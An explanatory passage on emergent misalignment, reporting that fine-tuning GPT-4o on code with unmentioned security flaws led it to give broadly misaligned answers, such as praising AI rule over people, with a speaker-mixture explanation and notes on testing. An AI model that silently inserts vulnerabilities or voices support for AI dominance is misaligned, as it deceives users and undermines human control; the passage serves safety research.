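Fine-tuning on narrow data can also change a model's behaviour on unrelated subjects. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests with answers that contained security flaws the assistant did not mention. They then asked the model open-ended questions unrelated to code. On eight selected questions, about 20% of its answers were misaligned, for example praising the idea of AI ruling over people, while the original GPT-4o gave no such answers. On a broader set of questions fixed in advance, the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers about 6% of the time.

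The effect varied between models and was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. It also depended on what the data implied about the assistant. Training on secure code did not cause it, and neither did training on the same insecure code when the user requested it for a computer security class.

The idea that a model is a mixture of speakers gives one explanation. In an invented example, a careful engineer has a weight of 0.95 and a malicious one 0.05, and they write insecure code for an ordinary request with probabilities of 0.02 and 0.4. The malicious engineer then accounts for

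0.05 × 0.4 / (0.05 × 0.4 + 0.95 × 0.02) ≈ 51%

of the insecure code, far more than its weight of 5%, so training on that code shifts weight towards it. That speaker would also answer other questions badly. If the user asks for insecure code for a class, both engineers are equally likely to write it. The malicious one's share stays at 5%, and training doesn't shift the weights.

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, studied what determines the size of the effect. They tried different learning schedules, but no strong run kept broad behaviour better aligned while fitting the narrow data equally well. Gentler training may therefore help less here than it does with refusals. The model's activations on a test question before narrow fine-tuning could predict how well aligned its answer would be afterwards. Training also shifted activations for training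 prompts and test questions in similar directions, which is consistent with one broad change affecting both.

A refusal test can miss this problem, because Betley and colleagues' model still refused harmful requests far more often than models trained to comply with them. Developers also have to ask ordinary open-ended questions and sample many answers. If 6% of a model's answers are misaligned, a sample of ten will contain no misaligned answers more than half the time, while a sample of 100 will almost always contain at least one.
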